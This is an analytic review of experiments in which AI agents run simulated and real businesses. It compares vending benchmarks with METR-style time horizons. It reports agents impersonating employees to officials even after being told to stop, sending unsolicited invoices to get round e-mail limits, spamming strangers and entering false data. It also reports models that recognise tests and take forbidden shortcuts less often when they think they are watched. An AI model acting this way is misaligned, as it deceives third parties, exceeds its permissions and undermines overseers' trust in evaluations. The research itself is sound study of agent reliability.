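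Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. These differences would be evidence that neither the level of the horizons nor their growth carries over.

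The evidence on growth is weaker than the evidence on level, because it covers only four months and the tasks were not a fixed set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If people assign harder tasks as agents improve, success rates can stay flat. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But the gap in level is probably too large for these differences in tasks to explain all of it.

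### Why strategy may not fit

A software task ends when the program works, so a faster engineer finishes sooner. A strategic task often runs for a fixed span of game time. The two people who finished the football simulation took four and ten hours, which METR's rule would count as a 6.3-hour task. But that number mostly reflects how quickly they clicked through 20 seasons, since a bad manager who keeps the job must play as many seasons as a good one.

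It is also unclear what would count as success. All 15 models succeeded if it means keeping the club until year 20. At least twelve succeeded if it means beating the best human score on average, and none did if it means matching the script that can read hidden information. A software task can have a similar problem when its tests are too lenient, but a business has no natural pass mark. It also has no natural end, so an agent with $10,000 on day 365 may have a healthy company or one about to collapse.

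Opponents cause a different problem because, unlike software tests, they can improve along with the models. An agent that gains 200 Elo points will win 76% of its games against an opponent that used to be its equal. If the opponent gains 200 points too, the agent will still win half, and a chart of its success rate will show no progress even though it plays much better. Researchers can avoid this by keeping old opponents unchanged, but then they measure skill against opponents from two years ago.

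Software and strategy also differ in the feedback they give. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the programmer can rerun the tests after every change. An agent running a business can't raise prices in March, then return to February and try the old price on the same customers, and a supplier who caught it lying will remember. So trial and error, which helps agents so much in software, may fail or do damage in strategic tasks.

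Training may widen this gap. Newsroom America's summary attributes much of the progress in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. This is a good argument about real companies, where results take months and have many causes, but it is weaker for simulated ones. The balance in a vending simulation is as easy to check as a software test, so a developer could train on thousands of simulated years, and scores might rise faster than the ability to run a real shop.

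### What the two kinds of work share

Software and strategy tasks both require an agent to keep a plan, notice when something has gone wrong, fix it and use tools correctly. Kwa, West and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons to better reliability, adaptability, reasoning and tool use, none of which is specific to programming.

The history of the vending machine tests fits this. *How to game the METR plot* reports a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of March 2025. Around that time, even the best vending agent had a run with no sales. By September 2026, the horizon was far longer and early collapse had become rare among the leading models. Better note-taking tools helped too, but the failures that became rare are the kind that better error correction would prevent.

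Software skill can also help more directly, as it did when Huang and Xiao had coding agents write programs to play Freeciv. An agent running a company could write code to check its stock or track its rivals' prices.

This doesn't cover the choice of what to aim for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's September figures, agents' work increased at every stage of research between January and August, but they still rarely did high-level planning. That could mean that they are bad at it, or just that researchers prefer to do it themselves. Andon Labs' results suggest a similar division, since the best vending agents now seem to differ more in commercial judgement than in how well they stay functional.

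### A straight line in dollars

In September 2026, the straight line Andon Labs fits through the record scores on Vending-Bench 2 had a slope of $822 a month and an R² of 0.95. METR's horizon rises exponentially, but this difference does not necessarily mean that strategy is improving more slowly than software.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody knows how dollars relate to task length. Suppose the best balance starts at $3,000 and rises by $822 a month, or $3,288 every four months. Either of the two invented histories in the table would produce these balances.

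| Month | Best balance | Task length, if each doubling adds $3,288 | Task length, if every five hours add $3,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | $6,288 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 | $9,576 | 20 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 | $12,864 | 40 hours | 20 hours |

The length of task agents can handle grows exponentially in the first history and linearly in the second, but the dollar earnings are the same in both. One vending machine also has a limited number of customers, so earnings must eventually level off even if agents become able to handle tasks of any length.

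The R² doesn't even show that the dollars grow linearly. Points spread evenly along a perfect exponential curve fit a straight line with an R² of about 0.97 if the value doubles twice, and about 0.93 if it doubles three times. It's better to fit several curves and check which best predicts scores left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the logarithm of METR's horizon.

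If the record rose by $822 a month, it would take almost five years to get from GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 to the $63,000 that Andon Labs expects from a strong human strategy. If it doubled every year, it would take about two years.

Grok's progress looks different in dollars than in ratios. In Andon Labs' September results, Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 earned $35, $3,887, $9,047 and $10,537. The largest dollar gain was $5,160, from 4.5 to 4.6, but the largest proportional gain was from 4.3 to 4.5, which multiplied the balance by 111. The next two versions multiplied it by 2.3 and 1.2. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement.

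The time a task takes humans doesn't provide such a scale either. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

### Good at software, poor at vending

Comparing individual models is a more direct test than comparing the two trends, since both trends could rise just because newer models are better at most things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares recent models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on a version of it limited to software benchmarks.

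| | General index | Software index | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | $15,515 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | $5,422 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | $9,619 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly better than GPT-6 Astra at software but earned about a third as much. Fable 5.1 also earned less than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged $8,018.

These cases rule out a tight link between software skill and vending income among strong models, but a loose link over several years is still possible. A difference of three index points is small, and a vending score also depends on the harness, the effort setting and how the model interprets the test. Even so, a buyer who chose the model that programs best to run a shop would be making a mistake.

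High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee good office work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What a strategic time horizon would need

Researchers could apply METR's method to business strategy by starting a simulated company from the same position each time and running it for a week, a month, a quarter or a year. Experienced people would play each version to establish the human times and a pass mark, such as the median expert's profit. Models would then play each version several times against suppliers and rivals that stay the same across model generations.

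Human play would take a lot of time. One person needed five hours to play 67 simulated days of the first vending test. At that pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, and four attempts at a single version would take more than 100 hours. METR needed a suite of 228 tasks, although many take only minutes.

The pass mark would also have to change with the length of the run. Nguyen and Fithian assume that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, an assumption that any time horizon requires. In the start-up simulation by Chen and colleagues, all the models tested over 50 days lost money, while some of the 500-day runs ended with large profits. If success meant making a profit, the longer task would look easier, because investments have time to pay off. Comparing each agent with experts on a run of the same length would solve this problem, as long as the experts knew how to play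 both lengths.

Human time isn't the only possible yardstick. Nguyen and Fithian describe time horizons as one case of a general approach, in which researchers estimate how hard each task is for models and relate that to something people already understand. For strategy, the strength of the opponent may work better. Chess ratings already do this, since an agent's rating is the strength of the opponent against which it scores 50%. But a rating leaves out length, so researchers would have to vary both:

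ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(length) − c × (opponent's rating)

Here a is the agent's general strength, and b and c measure how much longer runs and stronger opponents reduce its chances. If b is the same for every model, as it roughly seems to be in software, then short games against the right opponents would rank the models the same way as long ones. If b differs between models, the ranking can change with game length, and a buyer could use the size of the differences to work out how long a test has to be.

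## Experiments with real money and real goals over days and weeks

Since 2025 a handful of groups have given agents real money and real customers and let them work in real time, whereas in a simulation customers follow fixed rules and months pass in a few hours. The real-money experiments come closest to the work a company would hand over to an agent, but they are hard to interpret because most ran only once, staff stepped in when things went wrong, and nobody could hold the market constant.

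| Business | Model | Real time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about a month | Restocked it and acted as wholesaler |
| Office shop, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | several months | Stocked shelves, approved purchases, undid bad deals |
| Boutique in San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | from April 2026 | Two employees served customers |
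| Café in Stockholm | Gemini, later GPT | from April 2026 | Baristas made and served the coffee |
| Phone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 hours | Supplied a working app |
| Seven start-ups | a different model for each | up to 72 hours | Stopped runs that were bothering strangers |
| 15 online businesses | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 77 hours | Nothing, according to the rules |

### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

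Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius ran the first shop for Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The chart of its net worth that The Decoder reprinted covers 13 March to 17 April 2025.

Claudius could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers on the company's Slack. Its e-mails went only to Andon Labs, which restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

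The agent, Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused orders for harmful goods. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

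Claudius's most instructive failure involved a 25% discount for Anthropic employees. On an item that cost the shop $2 and sold for $3, the discount would lower the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When a customer pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Andrews and colleagues counted the same kind of gap between plans and actions in Civilization VI, but nobody there was asking the agent to break its commitments, while Claudius's customers kept asking for lower prices.

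Claudius also clearly lost coherence once while running the shop. On 31 March, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. When staff objected, it sent a series of e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fools' Day and inventing a meeting in which security had explained the episode as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. Claudius recovered while believing a false explanation, so a return to normal work isn't good evidence that an agent has understood its mistake.

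### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines used six different models and had more than 500 customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff intervened regularly.

Customers tried to trick the agents several times a day, and some succeeded. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" at which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent recorded the purchase as $1,000 of credit, then changed it to $50,000 after the customer corrected its arithmetic. It then let him pay the $1,000 bill out of the credit he was buying. During the same kind of promotion, an agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

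The promised goods would have cost about $493,000, while revenue was $40. The sale ended after a question about whether it was financially viable. The agent then wrote to Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders. Much of the recovery came from people. On its own, the agent might have kept the happy hour going until it went bankrupt. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped counter customers' exploitative requests, much as a reminder of the correct count helped the model in Serval's ledger test.

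Human approval prevented other losses. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to confirm every purchase, so no order went out. The sales and profit figures therefore reflect the supervisors' decisions as well as the agent's, and probably overstate how well the agent would have done alone.

Andon Labs also reports that agents gradually adopt more grandiose language when they exchange messages with each other or reread their own, and the problem seems to grow with the length of a run. When staff were slow to process refunds, one agent filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, such agents stop using their tools efficiently. This resembles the experiments in which models copied errors from their own history.

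### Procedures helped more than a boss

In its second phase, the office shop expanded to New York and London and began to make money. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what each item had cost.

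According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. The quoted prices and waiting times increased but became realistic. The procedure was a little like the scheduled goal reviews in SAGA, because it required a check instead of leaving it to the agent.

A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive. The vote that made a million-move puzzle solvable depended on independent errors, but these two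 agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots.

On some nights the two agents also exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts. A separate agent for T-shirts and other merchandise did better, probably because its job was clearly distinct.

Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same months, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. Staff had also grown tired of pestering the shop for deals, so part of the improvement may come from easier customers. Both agents were still ready to sign an engineer's proposed contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids this kind of contract. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon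 launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the newsroom's agent was quickly manipulated.

A short negotiation test with cooperative customers would have missed the main weakness of these shops. A test with a few customers trying to get free goods might have revealed it in an afternoon, since many of the worst deals took only a handful of messages. But it took weeks to see that the agents kept making similar mistakes after admitting them.

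### Raising money and filling a park

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents goals to pursue in the real world rather than a simulator, and most of these goals aren't about profit. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. The first goal, in spring 2025, was to raise money for charity. Four agents worked on it for a few hours a day over 30 days and collected about $2,000. The next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. In June, 23 people came to the celebration in a San Francisco park.

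The agents kept pursuing both goals for weeks, but they had a lot of help. Viewers could give them advice during the fundraiser, and a human volunteer hosted the event. The project's audience also makes the totals hard to interpret, because people may have donated or attended out of interest in the experiment. Without an audience, the same agents might have raised almost nothing.

### A boutique and a café

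In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a shop open to the public. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened on 10 April, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Its agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna decides on stock, prices, suppliers and hiring, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs legally employs the attendants and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the agent can't cost them their wages (Fortune, 2026).

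Luna posted job advertisements, held interviews and hired people, but it also made errors in the work schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that the agent expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Early sales were only about $2,000, although a new boutique with a human manager could also sell very little in its first weeks. Backlund has said the agent can do each of the tasks individually, but making a profit may need something more strategic. His simulation also started from the idea that the sub-tasks are easy but the whole task is hard.

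The café in Stockholm opened a few days later under an agent called Mona, which ran on Gemini. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press story in Daily Sabah, reports that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the shrinking budget is a poor measure of daily trading. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary of Andon Labs' work, reports that Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model took over, so the café's later results can't be attributed to a single model.

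Mona's purchases suggest that it often reasoned about one problem at a time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Mistakes like these can appear in a short run, but only if the setting includes details that the tester did not think to write down.

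In a more worrying incident, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name because it expected officials to answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it then did the same under another colleague's name. The agent may have lost the instruction or read it as covering only the first name. If a test had ended when the agent acknowledged the instruction, the result would have been scored as a success.

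### Spam, invoices and sleep

Bottleneck Labs, a start-up, has published two small tests of its own. It chose which episodes to highlight, but it published full logs for the larger test.

In the first experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours, $350 and full access to a Mac to grow a live iPhone app. It made 1,129 tool calls and improved some of the code, but spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the price six times, ending by making the app free. It also arranged to pay 50 testers to use the app, with an incentive to buy it, so the money it paid them would have come back as apparent growth.

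The harness caused some of these problems. The system for issuing payment cards was broken, websites blocked the agent as a bot, and a browser used up the computer's memory and froze it for three hours. Six price changes in half a day do look like poor persistence, since no price had time to attract customers. But with so few visitors, even a sensible price might have brought no sales.

In the second test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They made 27,053 tool calls, an average of nearly 3,900 each, which is comparable to a simulated year of vending. Their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself, and they spent about $360 plus $2,800 in model fees.

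Most agents chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting can be sensible when an agent is expecting replies, but this also looks like the inactivity in the simulated shops. Others were far too active. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and repeatedly sent them offers of a résumé service. When Qwen 3.8 reached its e-mail limits, it switched to sending strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would deliver them. Finding a way around the limits would count as persistence if the method had been acceptable. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents.

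None of the seven models made a real sale, and each ran only once, so they can't be ranked by revenue. The agents' main failure was not reaching customers. Their businesses had 11 authentic visitors in total, too few to establish that the products were bad. If 4% of visitors to an ordinary online shop buy something, 11 visitors would all leave without buying 64% of the time (0.96^11).

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

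Andon Labs designed a stricter version of this test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents invent their own businesses and compete for the highest real profit. Starting on 30 November 2026, three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists their tools as a bank account and debit card, online payments, web hosting, a browser, e-mail and the ability to start sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which had caused most of the trouble in Bottleneck Labs' test. Agents also had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

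All 15 businesses lost money. The spending column below is the loss plus the revenue.

| | Sales | Revenue | Spending per business | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18–$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95–$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130–$311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Its advertising cost an average of only $65 for each business. It would not agree to terms of service when a website required them, and it asked people for help 21 times although the rules allowed none. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Every entrant lost money, so an agent that left all five accounts untouched would have finished first with a profit of zero.

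The arithmetic of advertising explains why trying to sell was so costly. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and

profit per click = share of clicks that lead to a sale × revenue per sale − price of the click

Claude Fable 5.2 converted 1.7% of clicks into sales and earned about $63 per sale, or $1.08 per click on average. Its eleven sales imply roughly 650 clicks. If it spent its whole $1,711 on those clicks, each one cost about $2.60 and lost money on average. On these numbers, an agent that cared only about its balance after 77 hours would have done best to buy no clicks.

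But the same numbers make Fable's attempt look less hopeless than its rank does. Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At that rate, 650 clicks would have produced 26 sales and about $1,650, nearly enough to cover the spending. An agent can raise its conversion rate by learning which advertisements and pages work, and a business that has paid to learn this is worth more than its bank balance. The score doesn't count that value, much as the day-20 snapshot in the vending example left out the planner's new machines. Fable's most successful products were permit reports for builders ($316) and same-day funeral programmes ($338), though the funeral business still lost the most of all 15.

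The gap between first and second place could also be luck. If the ten results of Astra and Fable were assigned to the two models at random, a difference in average loss at least this large would occur about one time in four. The difference in sales is harder to attribute to chance. Four of Fable's five businesses sold something, and none of Astra's did. Random assignment would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, about one time in 20. So the test gives better evidence about which model can find customers than about which one manages money better.

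The experiment provides little evidence about persistence, because three days is hardly enough time for a plan to succeed or become outdated. The models did behave differently. Gemini 4 Neon needed the least help, but it twice entered an invented birth date on a form and promised customers things it didn't have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. The losses exclude the cost of running the models, so they understate how far these businesses were from being viable.

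### The same families in simulation and reality

All three model families in this test have also run the simulated vending machine, but Claude Fable 5.2 is the only version to have done both. The simulated balances for Fable and Gemini come from 新智元, and the others come from Andon Labs.

| | Simulated year, starting with $500 | Real business |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | $16,484 (Carbon) | lost $256 on average in 77 hours (Neon) |
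| GPT Astra | $15,515 (GPT-6) | lost $89 on average in 77 hours (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | lost $203 on average in 77 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | no new revenue in 24 hours |

For the first three rows, the rank correlation between simulated balance and real profit is −0.5, and so is the correlation with real revenue. Half of all possible orderings of three models give −0.5 or lower, so this is no evidence for or against simulation as a predictor of real results.

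Comparing dollars would be even less meaningful. The real businesses ran for 77 hours, less than 1% of a year. After three simulated days, a vending agent would often be below its starting balance too, because it had paid for stock that hadn't arrived. The simulated machine also has customers from the start, and its demand follows a formula. The real businesses had to choose a product, build a website and pay for every visitor, and much of their result depended on what advertising cost that week. They launched just before Christmas, which helped some ideas, such as a Santa-themed service, and perhaps hurt others.

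The simulation better predicted how agents break down. In early 2025, a simulated Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook a late delivery for a crisis and reported its daily fee to the FBI. A few weeks later, the real Claudius, running on the next Sonnet model, became confused about what it was and wrote repeatedly to company security. Both agents invented facts about their own situation and appealed to an authority. But the real shop lost much of its money by being generous to customers who haggled, and the simulation could not show this weakness because its designers had not included buyers who haggle.

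### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may recognise a simulation, but experiments with real businesses avoid this problem. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and traded timidly. It even remembered that every product in the simulation has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. According to an Andon Labs post relayed by 新智元, it paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods.

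Andon Labs says that caution was only part of the reason for the poor result, and a rough calculation supports this. The calculation assumes that goods at the better price would have cost 40% of revenue, leaving 60% as gross profit. Paying 40% more would raise the cost to 56% of revenue and cut gross profit to 44%. Without the overpayment, Fable's balance would have been about $13,000 instead of $9,628 if sales had stayed the same, still well short of GPT-6 Astra's. Suspicion may not explain all of the overpayment, since the model also haggled weakly. It also had trouble with its memory.

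The longer a simulation runs, the more likely an agent is to recognize that it is being tested. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of noticing a sign of the test, such as a supplier that closes at a suspiciously convenient moment, it has a 39% chance of noticing at least one over 50 steps. Over 365 simulated days, with one such chance a day, the probability rises to 97%. If the agent records its suspicion in its notes, it will reread it each simulated day. Card games have less of this problem because they are openly games, so the agent has no reason to act as if they were anything else.

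Suspicion can change an agent's behaviour in different ways. An agent that expects traps may order too little, while one that thinks nobody real is involved may take more risks or treat customers worse, as when Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a refund. An agent may also behave better because it thinks someone is watching. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a programming environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

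That experiment used a single environment, and Fable 5.2 still exploited a badly designed test elsewhere. It was also about cheating, so it doesn't tell us how suspicion affects profits. Anthropic's own audits show that the issue is common but don't measure its effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites audits in which a judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released alongside Fable 5.2, and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither how much the choices changed nor in which direction.

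Suspicion that the game is a test changes the rankings only if it affects some models more than others. If it reduced every model's profit by a fifth, the order would stay the same. If it mainly affects the models that know the benchmark best, a newer and more capable model can fall behind an older one that treats the game as real. According to AI Engineer, when Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.7, Andon Labs first thought something was wrong with the benchmark. Models recognizing the benchmark could be one such problem, but the company has suggested that Opus 4.8 did worse because information was lost when the harness compacted the history.

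peralice's method would suit a long simulation. Testers could run the same model several times with a line saying that this is a benchmark, several times with a line of equal length about something else, and compare order sizes, purchase prices and final balances. They could also rename the products and change the demand formula, so that a model which remembers the paper gains nothing from it.

Andon Labs is trying to combine simulated and real-world tests. ZenML describes "digital clones", in which Andon Labs copies the state of a real business into a simulation and lets agents continue from there. Testers can run a clone many times from the same day, which they can't do with a real business. A clone also starts with a history of real customers, so at first it contains fewer clues that it is a simulation. But the customers are simulated from that day on, and a longer run gives the agent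 more time to notice.
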